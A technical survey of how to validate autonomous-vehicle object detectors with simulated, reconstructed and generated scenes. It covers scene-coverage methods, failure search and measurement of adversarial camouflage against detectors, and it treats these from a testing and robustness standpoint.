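A generative driving model, often called a world model, has no 3D scene to render. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* documents the process in unusual detail:

1. A conventional simulator keeps track of the road and everyone on it. It draws them from the camera's viewpoint as a simple map, with coloured lines for lanes and plain boxes for vehicles and pedestrians.
2. The user supplies a first image and a text that describes the weather, the light and the time of day.
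3. The model starts from random noise and removes it in two steps, guided by the map, the text and its own earlier images. The result is 8 new images for one camera, or 16 for each of four.
4. The driving system receives the images and chooses a path, the simulator moves everything accordingly, and the cycle repeats.

The developers trained the model on about 21,000 hours of driving. It can generate things that reconstructions handle badly, such as walking pedestrians, snow and moving windscreen wipers. As simulated cars moved away from the recorded route, NVIDIA's reconstructions of the same scenes quickly lost realism, while the realism of the generated video changed much less.

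In a rendered scene, the labels and the pixels come from the same geometry, but a generative model takes the labels as input and may produce video that doesn't match them. The paper tests for this by running BEVFormer on the generated video and comparing its detections with the vehicle boxes on the map. BEVFormer reached an AP of 0.400 on video from the final model, but without its score on the matching real video, we can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the generator.

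The paper measures realism with the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video and is lower for more realistic video. An intermediate version of the model had a distance of 31.7 and an AP of 0.221. The final version, which used a faster, cruder decoder, had a distance of 45.4 and an AP of 0.376. Its video was less realistic by this measure but followed the map much better, so a video can look more realistic without showing the right objects more accurately.

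A generator that fails to draw everything in its map distorts the detector's miss rate. Suppose the map contains 1,000 pedestrians, the generator omits 30, and the detector misses 20 of the remaining 970. The measured miss rate is 5%, although the detector missed only 2.1% of the visible pedestrians. The team might then use a second detector to exclude every pedestrian that it can't find. That removes the 30 omitted pedestrians, but perhaps also 15 of the 20 faint ones that the first detector missed, and the measured rate falls to 5 out of 955, or 0.5%. Checking the 50 misses by eye would be slower but much safer.

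Objects that the map doesn't contain cause the opposite problem. OmniDreams reports that painting an unusual object into the first image often distorted the video, because the map had no box for the object. Deleting random boxes of moving objects during further training solved this by teaching the model to continue what was already in the image. The object now moves plausibly, but it still has no box, so detecting it will count as a false positive unless someone labels the video by hand. A model trained to draw traffic without boxes might also add traffic that was in neither the map nor the first image.

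Errors also build up because each new image depends on earlier ones. In 20-second videos, the measured distance from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. A hazard that appears late in a generated drive is therefore shown less realistically than an early one. In the four-camera version, the car's path is fixed for 533 milliseconds at a time, during which it travels 7.4 metres at 50 km/h. Emergency braking could therefore start up to 533 milliseconds late through no fault of the driving system.

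### What developers have compared with reality

Developers of these simulators more often compare how the car drives than what its detector reports. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a score of 99.7% for the simulator built by Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks. The company recreated real drives in simulation, ran the same driving software in both, and defined the score as 100% minus the average relative distance between the two paths. Urtasun argues convincingly for comparing each real drive with its simulated copy. Two sets of drives can contain the same number of hard brakes for entirely different reasons, and overall statistics would hide that.

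The score is hard to interpret. The article doesn't specify how many drives the score covers or what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance driven, 0.3% of a 20-second drive at 100 km/h is 1.7 metres, or about half the width of a lane. The five examples are lane changes and merges, in which a truck could keep to its path even if its detector missed several distant cars.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives, 138 at intersections and 75 on curves, with NVIDIA's reconstructions of them. It measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre. For both measures, the correlation between simulation and reality was above 0.9. NVIDIA cites this work as evidence that drives in AlpaSim, its open-source simulator, are realistic enough to improve real-world validation. That holds for those two averages, but a correlation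 can be high even if every simulated distance is too long, and the nearest vehicle's distance probably depends more on the recorded traffic than on the quality of the images. Luo and colleagues also warn that averages may not capture safety-critical behaviour.

OmniDreams has only indirect evidence of this kind. Its developers ran four driving models in 501 scenes, once with generated images and once with reconstructions, and the models ranked in the same order both times by their rate of collisions and road departures. The developers treat the reconstruction as a stand-in for reality and count incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded route, where the reconstruction should be most reliable. The comparison included no real drives. The ranking was also easy to get right, since three of the four models were versions of the same model using one, two and four cameras.

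Other companies have published less. Waymo describes controlling its world model through driving actions, scene layout and language. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what Waymo's own cameras and lidar would have recorded. Waymo shows videos of the tornado, the elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, but no measured comparison with reality. Wayve, a British developer, controls its world models similarly, through what *GAIA-2* (2025) calls structured conditioning. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says that tests in the successor, GAIA-3, closely mirror real driving results and that it now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. The report gives no figures for how closely the results match. The rule for rejecting a scene can change the result as much as the detector does, as the example of the 1,000 pedestrians shows.

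The most open test of driving software in reconstructed scenes is the AlpaSim challenge, which reopened in September 2026. Entrants submit a complete driving model, and the organizers run it in thousands of scenes that the entrants have never seen. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by one of the organizers, explains that the score penalizes collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. The challenge compares driving models with each other in simulation, but it doesn't compare the simulation with real driving or score detections.

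A simulated test also depends on correct scoring, however good its images are. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) reports that its scoring software had wrongly failed cars for leaving their lateral corridor. On October 22, the organizers announced that they had corrected the error and re-evaluated the existing results. In an earlier version, some scenes recorded violations even when the car followed the original human driver's route. Replaying that route is an easy way to check any reconstructed scene, because a failure probably means the simulator is at fault.

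### Recorded appearance or unrecorded events

A scene reconstructed from a recording includes details that an artist might not think to add, such as worn lane paint or a crooked sign. But it covers only one street, in the light and weather of one drive, with the people who happened to be there. Such scenes can support a claim about the detector's miss rate on known routes by day, as long as the tester has run the detector on both the recording and the reconstruction and knows how much the results differ.

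A generator can add snow to a recorded street, but if nobody has filmed that street in snow, the team has no footage to check the image against. The same problem arises with a generated elephant in a night scene. If the detector misses the elephant, the team can try to reproduce the possible failure with a real animal or a physical model of one. A detection is very weak evidence that the detector would find a real elephant, because the generated one may be easier to see.

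Combining the two methods doesn't fully remove this trade-off. NVIDIA has trained a version of OmniDreams to repair the blur, ghosts and gaps in reconstructed images. The repaired images look better, but the model could turn a smeared pedestrian into either a sharp pedestrian or clean road, and both would look real. The AlpaSim organizers planned to switch on a generative model called Harmonizer for the final runs of one track but not the other, so finalists in the first track would drive on different images than in their initial runs. A team that uses such a repair step in a safety test should keep both versions of every image and run the detector on each. Where the detections differ, the nearest recorded photograph may show which version is right.

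## Choosing scenes and searching for rare failures

A team can render, reconstruct or generate far more scenes than it can check, so it has to choose which ones to run. It starts with the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, light and traffic in which the car should work.

### Factors, levels and coverage

The tester breaks the operating conditions into factors and gives each factor a few levels. A test of pedestrian detection might use ten factors: the time of day, weather, road surface, street lighting, background, the pedestrian's distance, height, posture and clothing, and how much of the pedestrian is visible. The levels for distance could be 5–10, 10–20, 20–40, 40–60 and 60–80 metres.

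Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take 113 days to render at one image a second. But a failure may need only two or three factors to have particular values, whatever the values of the others. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors and 25 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 1,125 pairs of values. There are 120 ways to choose three factors and 125 combinations for each choice, which makes 15,000 triples. Every image has a value for every factor, so it contains 45 pairs and 120 triples. Coverage is the share of all possible pairs or triples that appear in at least one test image.

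Random sampling needs many more scenes to cover triples of levels than to cover pairs. If all levels are equally likely, the chance that 100 random scenes lack a given pair is (24/25)¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. For a given triple it is (124/125)¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. Suppose the detector misses crouching pedestrians in dark clothing on wet roads. Almost half of all 100-scene tests would contain no such scene, even though the team could report 98% coverage of pairs.

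A covering array is a test set that contains every pair, or every triple, of values at least once. Here it needs at least 25 images for pairs and 125 for triples. NIST, the US standards institute, offers a tool that builds these arrays. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures it studied, and that nearly all failures involved six or fewer. If that holds, testing all combinations of four to six values is almost as good as testing everything.

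The rule comes from ordinary software, and *TestifAI* (2026), a method for testing neural networks, treats it as an assumption. A program usually fails every time its triggering condition holds, but a detector may fail on only some of the images that meet the condition, depending on the exact pose or the folds in a coat. If it fails on 20% of the images with a given triple, a test with one such image has an 80% chance of missing the failure, even with 100% coverage.

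The coverage figure also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. If the type and severity of the weather are separate factors, a set that covers all pairs includes fog at night and severe weather at night, but it may not include dense fog at night. If "dense fog" is one level of a single weather factor, the set must include dense fog at night, which requires more images.

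Ruling out impossible combinations also changes the number to cover. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which constraints reduce 36 combinations to 34. Someone testing a driving system would exclude a high sun at midnight. Excluding pedestrians on motorways would also raise the coverage figure, but it would remove a real hazard from the tests.

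Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, propose that testers keep splitting the levels until every scene within a combination of levels has the same probability of failure. For example, the level "20–40 metres" is too coarse if the detector misses 2% of pedestrians at 22 metres and 15% at 38 metres.

### What each way of choosing scenes supports

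| Method | How it picks scenes | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling by real frequency | Draws each condition as often as it occurs on the road | An overall miss rate, with little evidence on rare conditions |
| Grid | Runs every combination of two or three factors and fixes the rest | How the miss rate changes with those factors in that setting |
| Pairwise set | Includes every pair of values at least once | No pair of values makes the detector fail every time |
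| Importance sampling | Draws rare hazards more often, then corrects with weights | An overall miss rate and a more precise rate for the hazards |
| Guided search | Uses earlier results to pick the next scene | Particular failures exist in the simulator |

Sampling encounters at their real-world frequency is the most direct way to estimate a miss rate, but if a hazard occurs in one encounter in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of not including it.

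Pairwise sets have the opposite weakness, because they contain rare combinations about as often as common ones. Wiesbrock and Großmann ran the object detector CenterNet on COCO photographs selected to cover pairs, triples or quadruples of labels. The selection overrepresented rare combinations, so the results did not reproduce the detector's stated quality. The tester can correct this scene-mix error if the real frequencies of the combinations are known.

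In a second experiment, Wiesbrock and Großmann tested a network that classifies the attributes of pedestrians and had a stated accuracy of 95.5%. Testing it on a uniform selection of images gave a clearly different figure. Matching the frequency of each attribute brought the estimate much closer to the stated accuracy, and modelling how the attributes depend on each other brought it closer still. The images came from the network's own training data, so the experiment shows that the weighting works, but not how well the network would do on new images. Dependencies between attributes also matter on the road. If 10% of pedestrians are children and 2% of encounters happen after midnight, multiplying the two gives 0.2% for encounters with children after midnight, which is surely too high.

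Importance sampling applies the correction scene by scene. Let p(s) be the frequency of scene s on the road and q(s) its frequency in the test. With m_i = 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian in scene i, and 0 otherwise,

miss rate ≈ (1/n) Σ w(s_i) m_i,  where w(s) = p(s) / q(s).

Suppose children running out from between parked cars make up 0.1% of encounters, and the tester includes them in half of 1,000 test scenes. The detector misses 100 of these 500 children and 5 of the 500 other pedestrians, so the raw miss rate is 10.5%. Each child has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each other pedestrian has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The corrected miss rate is (100 × 0.002 + 5 × 1.998)/1,000, or about 1.02%.

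The test gives a fairly precise miss rate of 20% for the children. A sample of 1,000 scenes drawn by real frequency would have contained about one such child. The overall miss rate is now less precise because it depends mostly on 5 misses in ordinary scenes, and one more would raise it by 0.2 percentage points. The method also needs a reliable p(s), and it can't correct for scenes that the test never samples.

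### Guided search

A guided search uses the detector's results to look for scenes where it fails. It starts with random scenes and scores each one by how close the detector came to failing, for example by how confidently it detected a pedestrian. It keeps the scenes where the detector did worst, changes or recombines their settings, and repeats until it reaches a set limit on computation.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) applies this kind of search to rendered car interiors. It tests models that describe an image in words or answer questions about it, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. A second score rewards scenes that differ from earlier ones, because a search can otherwise return the same suitcase in slightly different positions. The search reached up to 10 times the failure rate of random scenes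 and up to 3.6 times their coverage.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. The tester assigns probabilities to disturbances over time, such as rain that disrupts the measurements in each frame. The search then looks for the sequence of disturbances x₁ … x_T that has the highest probability p(x₁) p(x₂) … p(x_T) among those that end in a failure. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) applied the method to a system that detects and tracks vehicles from lidar points. The search found more failures than random sampling did, and they were shorter and more likely. In one, simulated rain made another vehicle appear to turn into the car's lane. The ranking of failures by likelihood is only as good as the assumed model of rain.

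If a search returns 300 failures in 1,000 scenes, the 30% mostly measures how well the search concentrates on bad scenes. Importance weights could convert it into an estimate of the failure rate in operation, but the tester would need to know how likely the search was to pick each scene, and a typical genetic search doesn't provide that probability. A practical alternative is to use the search only to find the dangerous region, and then sample that region at random. If the failures cluster around pedestrians in grey coats, 20 to 30 metres away, against a low sun, the tester might draw 500 random scenes from this region and find a miss rate of 40%. If 0.05% of the encounters in real recordings fall in the region, it contributes 0.02 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The tester still needs a separate sample from the rest of the operating conditions.

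A search also readily finds flaws in the simulator, because a badly rendered shadow that hides a pedestrian scores as well as a real weakness of the detector. Sorokin and colleagues reduced this problem by searching in two simulators at once. *SimFusion* (2026) is a variant for driving systems that needs less computation. A trained predictor estimates whether a fast simulator and a detailed one would agree on a scene, and the method runs the detailed one only when agreement is doubtful. The method relies on the detailed simulator being right but doesn't check that it is.

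Neither approach can reveal a failure that occurs only in reality. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) runs a small number of tests on both a simulated system and the target system it represents and uses the results to choose the next tests. On robot tasks, it found cases where only the target system failed.

### 3DB and its successors

Much of this work follows the pattern of *3DB*, a tool for testing vision models in rendered 3D scenes. Researchers at MIT and Microsoft released it in 2021 and presented it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022. The user supplies 3D models and backgrounds, chooses which factors to vary (such as pose, zoom, texture and lighting), and picks a search method. The tool renders the scenes, runs the model on them and shows where it fails. It supports object detectors, but the published experiments used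 ResNet-18, a network that labels the main object in an image without locating it.

Some of the results would have been hard to guess:

- Average accuracy was five times lower in front of one background, a grey pier, than in front of another, a factory yard.
- A coffee mug was easiest to recognize against skies, fields and mountains and hardest indoors and in cities, although mugs belong indoors. Cluttered backgrounds seem to have distracted the network.
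- Covering objects with animal skin textures cut accuracy by 90–95% on images that the network had previously classified correctly.
- The network usually recognized an orange at double size, but not in front of one particular mountain landscape. Testing size and background separately would have missed this.
- Changing the liquid in the mug changed the answer for about four in five viewpoints. "Coffee mug" was most likely when the mug contained coffee.

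The network did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, so the researchers suspected that the contents mattered and added a factor for the mixture of water, milk and coffee. This led to the last finding, which a search over the original factors could not have produced.

The researchers then checked the simulator against a real room. For each object, they picked five renders that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, used a phone app to arrange the real object in the same way, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill.

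This is good evidence that failures found in the simulator can be real, but much weaker evidence about the scenes the network passed. Suppose the 85% agreement applies equally to passes and failures, and the network fails 20 of 1,000 simulated scenes. In reality, it would fail about 17 of those 20, plus 15% of the 980 scenes it passed, or 147. Its real failure rate would be about 16%, compared with 2% in simulation. Agreement on passes may be much higher than 85%, since half of the scenes in the check were failures by design, but the overall figure can't rule out a real failure rate of 16%.

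Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, extended the approach to 2,618 3D models and 20 image classifiers. They varied nine factors of camera, light and background, using 5,000 images per model in their main analysis. They chose the settings by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are images and uses every slice once. This covers the whole range with fewer images than a grid would need. Camera distance had the largest effect on average, and lighting had much less. This ranking depends on the ranges chosen. Distance varied by a factor of eight, and a narrower range would have made it look less important. Galella and colleagues say that MAPS compares models and is not intended to measure absolute robustness in deployment.

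### Searches on object detectors

In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to paint unusual objects into real street photographs. They compared detection results for these objects with those for real objects, such as toys, placed on the road. The miss rates in this table are calculated from their counts at a very low confidence threshold of 0.1. Four of the five detectors take a text prompt, which was "object" for these figures.

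| Detector | 179 real objects | 3,539 generated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 14% | 16% |
| OmDet | 15% | 25% |
| MDETR | 21% | 38% |
| Faster R-CNN (no prompt) | 79% | 38% |
| YOLO-World | 88% | 89% |

The five detectors rank in the same order in both columns, but for some of them the two miss rates differ widely. Faster R-CNN's miss rate on generated objects was half its rate on real ones, and in a test with generated objects alone it would have looked about equal to MDETR. The generated and real objects were also of different kinds, so not all of the difference comes from the image generator. Grounding DINO's low miss rate came with more than ten false positives per real image.

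The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. With "something on the street", Grounding DINO missed 44% of the real objects. Some scenes produced misses almost regardless of which object the generator put there, and Mütze and colleagues conclude that location matters more than the kind of object. A team with a limited budget should probably vary an obstacle's position before adding more kinds of obstacle.

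*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) changed one factor at a time in simulated tests of pedestrian detection. The detector failed systematically on children, had trouble at short distances and got worse in fog. The fog test consisted of five runs with adults and five with children. So few runs can expose a severe weakness, but even if the detector had passed all five with one group, its real failure rate for that group could still have been as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

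### Objects and events that nobody modelled

All these methods choose among scenes that the simulator can produce, and the simulator contains only the objects, materials and interactions that someone put into it. Suppose a team wants to show a miss rate of at most 0.01%, but unmodelled events make up 0.1% of encounters and the detector misses half of them. Those misses alone add 0.05 percentage points to the miss rate, which is five times the limit, however many scenes the team runs.

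| Omission | Why a simulator may lack it | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a costume | The human models wear ordinary clothes | The detector misses the person |
| Load on a trailer | The vehicle models come without cargo | The box ends at the trailer, although planks stick out two metres behind it |
| Person reflected in a shop window | The reflections come from a stored panorama without passers-by | The detector reports a person on the pavement who isn't there |
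| Person leaning into an open car boot | The software places people and cars separately | The detector misses the person, the car or both |

The last case resembles one from a real recording in *Check Your Blind Spots*. A fast first detector missed a car that stood partly in the lane with a person at its open boot, and the driving system would have kept its speed. A simulator may well contain parked cars and pedestrians in every position and still lack this scene, because nobody modelled a person loading a car. It may also lack clothing with patterns made to fool detectors.

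Incidents are the most obvious source of missing cases. The team can try to recreate every crash, near miss and unexplained braking event with its existing models. If it can't, it has found an omission. But incidents are rare and reveal omissions only after the harm is done, so the team also needs to search ordinary recordings.

Software can narrow down where to look. *Failing to Learn* (2017) described an early method that runs a detector on unlabelled drives. It uses object tracking and stereo vision to find inconsistencies in the detector's output, such as an object that disappears and comes back. The method can't find objects that the detector never reports, which might include a person in a strange costume. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model, and treats disagreement as a sign that the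 detector has missed a person. This could catch some objects that the detector never reports, unless the general model has the same blind spot. A team should therefore also have people look through a random sample of frames and note everything that the simulator lacks. Even then, some real variation may be impossible to predict and therefore to model, as Hofmeijer and colleagues point out.

### Turning scenes into test cases with ISO 34505

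A long list of omissions and search results needs to be prioritized. ISO 34505, published for this purpose in June 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers scenarios for vehicles that drive themselves without constant human supervision (level 3 and higher). It gives methods for evaluating test cases by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity, for measuring how well a set of test cases covers the requirements and operating conditions, and for optimizing sets of prioritized cases.

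By these criteria, planks on a trailer would probably rank high, since they are fairly common and dangerous. An elephant on the road is dangerous but so rare that most teams could leave it until later. A pedestrian's reflection in a window is common and usually harmless, unless the car brakes hard for it with a lorry behind.

The standard also lists what a test case must contain, including an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform and an expected result. For the planks, the objective could be to check that the detector's box includes the load. The inputs would be the trailer model, the length of the planks and the light, and the platform would be a particular version of the renderer. The expected result could be an IoU of at least 0.7 in every frame within 40 metres. ISO 34505 addresses whole driving systems, so a team that tests only a detector has to derive limits like these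 itself.

### Sifakis's objection to simulated mileage

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, doubts that any of this proves safety. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an October interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 肖 (2026) asked him about a US company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Sifakis called the claim a false proposition from a technical point of view. In his view, simulated miles mean nothing unless the company relates them to real miles and states the weather, the roads and the vehicle's configuration. The deeper problem is that engineers have a theory of coverage for conventional software but none for automated vehicles, so they have no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. Sifakis added that a car performs about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, which are easier to check one by one than in combination.

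Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes the argument in more detail. A tester of ordinary software can count which lines of code the tests have run, but neural networks have no comparable measure. Random testing is not enough because there are too many possible scenarios. Testing only the hardest cases is not enough either, because a system that handles a complex junction may fail at a simpler one.

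The evidence for that last point comes from experiments by Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested four open-source driving systems in situations with finely tuned positions and speeds, and found accidents and traffic violations that random simulation would have been very unlikely to produce. To simplify coverage, their method originally assumed that a system that succeeds in a critical case will also succeed in less critical ones. Sifakis now cites the results as evidence that this assumption is false. The experiments concerned driving decisions, but a detector could easily behave the same way, as the example of the mug that was hardest to recognize indoors suggests.

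The objection to bare mileage is sound, because a billion miles on an empty motorway by day would reveal almost nothing about detecting children at dusk. The rejection of random testing goes too far. If the simulator is accurate, a random sample with the right mix of scenes gives an average miss rate without any theory of coverage, although it covers rare hazards badly. Sifakis also has an interest in the debate as chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis and testing them in simulation and on the road.

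Coverage can be useful even without a complete theory if the team measures it against real data. Li and Wang (2023), in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ask for criteria to show that a simulation covers a large share of the relevant real situations, and Sifakis also wants these criteria to come from statistics of real traffic. Suppose a team records 50,000 encounters with pedestrians and assigns each to one of the 9,765,625 combinations of levels. A test with 2,000 images covers at most 0.02% of the combinations, but because real encounters cluster, the images might match the combinations of 46,000 recorded encounters, or 92%. The team can then render images for the combinations found in the other 4,000.

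The recordings can also be used to estimate roughly how often the car will meet a combination they don't contain. I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of future encounters with an unrecorded combination is about equal to the share of recorded encounters whose combination occurred exactly once. If 1,500 of the 50,000 recorded encounters have such a combination, about 3% of future encounters will have a new one. The rule assumes that the car keeps driving on similar roads. It also covers only the factors on the list, so a costume doesn't make a combination new unless the clothing factor has a level for costumes.

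Coverage of 92% doesn't show that the detector works in 92% of encounters. According to Li and colleagues, a coverage measure could support that conclusion only if two test sets with the same coverage gave about the same score. A team can check this by building two sets that cover the same combinations of factors with different 3D models, streets and random details. If the detector misses 3% of pedestrians in one set and 9% in the other, and the sets are large enough to rule out chance, the list of factors omits something that affects the detector's performance.

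## Testing adversarial patterns on simulated objects

Most lists of factors leave out surface patterns designed to make a detector fail. An adversarial patch is such a pattern on a flat sheet, attached to something like a sign or the back of a truck. Adversarial camouflage covers an object's whole surface, usually a vehicle's, so it works from more sides. A team can measure how often its cars drive in fog, but the frequency of adversarial patterns depends on whether anyone wants to attack. Testing with these patterns can therefore show that a failure is possible, and from which views, but it provides little information about the everyday miss rate.

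### Flat edits and 3D scenes

The simplest test is to paste the pattern into a photograph. Software can rotate, shrink or brighten the pasted pattern, but the photograph has no 3D surface to attach it to. On a real car, a patch 60 cm wide looks 21 cm wide when viewed from 70° to the side. A wing mirror may hide part of it, and a shadow may fall across the rest. At 40 metres, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records the patch as 15 pixels wide at most. A 3D scene reproduces these effects from its geometry.

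Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared how well 3D reconstructions and flat image edits predict the success of a physical patch. They reconstructed real scenes from photographs, attached patches to surfaces in the reconstructions and rendered them from new viewpoints. In seven scenes, they checked both methods against matching photographs of the physical patch. Overall attack success agreed with the photographs to 99.30% for the reconstructions and 93.54% for the flat edits. The overall figures understate the flat edits' error, which was worst in close views from the side, where they could predict high success for a patch that almost never worked in reality. Many patches also failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances, so a single success rate describes them poorly.

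A 3D scene still needs realistic shading. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues showed this in *ACTIVE* (2023) for a series of vehicle camouflages that began with *CAMOU* in 2019. They fully rendered four patterns developed with simplified renderers, using Unreal Engine 4, the game engine behind CARLA. The table gives YOLOv3's AP for detecting the car, in percent.

| Camouflage | Simplified renderer | Unreal Engine |
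|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.6 |
| DAS | 88.6 | 96.1 |
| FCA | 52.1 | 92.3 |
| DTA | 16.9 | 42.0 |
| ACTIVE | 1.3 | 7.3 |

FCA lost most of its effect. Suryanto and colleagues observed that light reflected from the bodywork hid much of the DAS and FCA patterns, and the simplified renderer could not draw such reflections.

### The random-pattern control

A sound test renders the same views with the clean object, with a random pattern on it, and with the adversarial pattern. *CARLA-GEAR*, a tool Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues first released in 2022, automates this for patches on billboards and on the back of a truck. For each of ten situations, they rendered 50 test images without a patch, 50 with a random patch, and 50 with each adversarial patch. A shared random seed put the same cars and pedestrians in the same places, so only the patch differed.

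Suppose a detector finds a plain car in 380 of 400 views. It misses the car in 228 of those 380 views when the car has the adversarial pattern, and in 95 when it has a random pattern. The usual attack success rate is 228/380, or 60%. But the random pattern causes misses in 25% of the views, so the adversarial design adds only 35 percentage points. The tester should split these figures by angle and distance, because a car that the detector misses only from above poses little risk to the driver behind it.

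A random pattern can cause misses because it hides edges and makes the car look unlike anything in the training images. Suryanto and colleagues measured this effect using five car models in CARLA and 14,400 images per pattern. The table gives AP in percent for three of their detectors.

| Pattern on the car | YOLOv3 | YOLOv7 | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 86.0 | 92.5 | 83.8 |
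| Random | 66.9 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Simple camouflage, not adversarial | 60.7 | 69.6 | 49.9 |
| CAMOU | 60.2 | 82.7 | 33.3 |
| DTA | 32.2 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| ACTIVE | 22.6 | 41.6 | 14.7 |

Compared with normal paint, ACTIVE lowers Deformable DETR's score by 69 points and YOLOv7's by 51. But the random pattern already lowers them by 36 and 7 points, so the adversarial design adds a loss of 33 points for Deformable DETR and 44 for YOLOv7. As a share of its score with the random pattern, Deformable DETR still loses more, 69% against 51%. A test report should therefore give the scores for normal paint, the random pattern and ACTIVE instead of a single net figure. Deformable DETR's weakness on random patterns also matters in its own right, since vans with adverts and graffiti are common on real roads.

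The random-pattern control also helps identify weak attacks. In a separate comparison on one car model, FCA lowered YOLOv3's AP from 90.7 to 76.9, but the random pattern lowered it further, to 70.0.

The measured effect of an adversarial patch also depends on the choice of control. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, pasted patches onto COCO photographs and averaged AP across three detectors. The mean was 28.3 with their adversarial patch, 50.5 with a white patch and 56.3 with random noise. The adversarial design therefore appears to lower AP by 22 points compared with the white patch and by 28 compared with the noise. Several random patterns of the same size, with similar colours and detail, would make a fairer control than either of these.

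In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared every attack on vehicles in aerial images with a control of the same size. They found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. Subtracting the control's success rate left at most 2.6 percentage points on each of four detectors.

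### Simulated and printed results

An exact three-way comparison is hard to arrange outdoors because the light and camera position change between photographs. *PADetBench* (2024) gives this as a reason for testing in simulation, where it compared 23 attacks on 48 detectors. Other researchers have printed their patterns as well as simulating them, which allows a rough check of the simulated results.

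Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two Tesla Model 3 cars at 1:10 scale, one plain and one camouflaged, and took 240 photographs of each in five places. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered a 1:18 factory model with printed matte film. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a full-size Audi and recorded 150 samples for each paint scheme with a six-camera rig. They tested models that combine the camera images into a map of the surroundings. Shrestha and colleagues printed decals and photographed them from above.

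| Study and detector | Simulated result | Physical result | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suryanto and colleagues, YOLOv3 | AP 86.0 → 22.6 | AP 90.8 → 8.8 | Two 1:10 cars, 240 photographs each |
| Suryanto and colleagues, YOLOv7 | AP 92.5 → 41.6 | AP 95.0 → 48.8 | The same photographs |
| Liu and colleagues, detectors used in the design | 76.8% success | 65.7% success | One 1:18 car, various angles and distances |
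| Liu and colleagues, other convolutional networks | 82.1% success | 72.8% success | The same car |
| Liu and colleagues, vision transformers | 80.0% success | 70.6% success | The same car |
| Lyu and colleagues, BEVFormer-base | AP 61.8 → 19.1 | 49.6% success | One full-size car, 150 samples per paint scheme |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 12.1% success | At most 13.3% success | Printed decals |

Liu and colleagues' results look like the cleanest comparison, with a loss of 9 to 11 points for each group of detectors. They attribute the loss mainly to the CARLA scenes, which did not copy the places where they photographed the model. The loss therefore combines rendering error with error from the different mix of scenes, and nobody can say how much of it a better renderer would recover.

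Suryanto and colleagues' camouflage worked better in the photographs than in simulation against YOLOv3, but slightly worse against YOLOv7. The camera looked down at up to 45° in simulation and only up to 30° in the photographs, and this angle affected the attack more than distance or rotation did. The two sets of images also showed different cars and places. The experiment is good evidence that the attack can still work when printed, but these differences make it a poor estimate of the sim-to-real gap.

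The simulated and physical results from Lyu and colleagues are even harder to compare. The simulated result is a fall in AP, whereas the physical one is the percentage of cars detected in normal paint that the model missed when they were camouflaged. The researchers also retrained the models briefly on simulated images before the simulated test, because the original models did badly on them. The simulated scores are therefore for the retrained models rather than the originals.

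The outdoor test had no random pattern, so any unusual paint might have produced part of the 49.6% success rate. The test did include an older adversarial pattern, CNCA, which succeeded 30.0% of the time on the same model. If the light and camera positions were similar, covering the car with an unusual pattern cannot by itself explain the difference of about 20 points. Across four models, the new camouflage succeeded 42% to 64% of the time, which is a serious weakness in the detectors even if a random pattern would account for some of that success.

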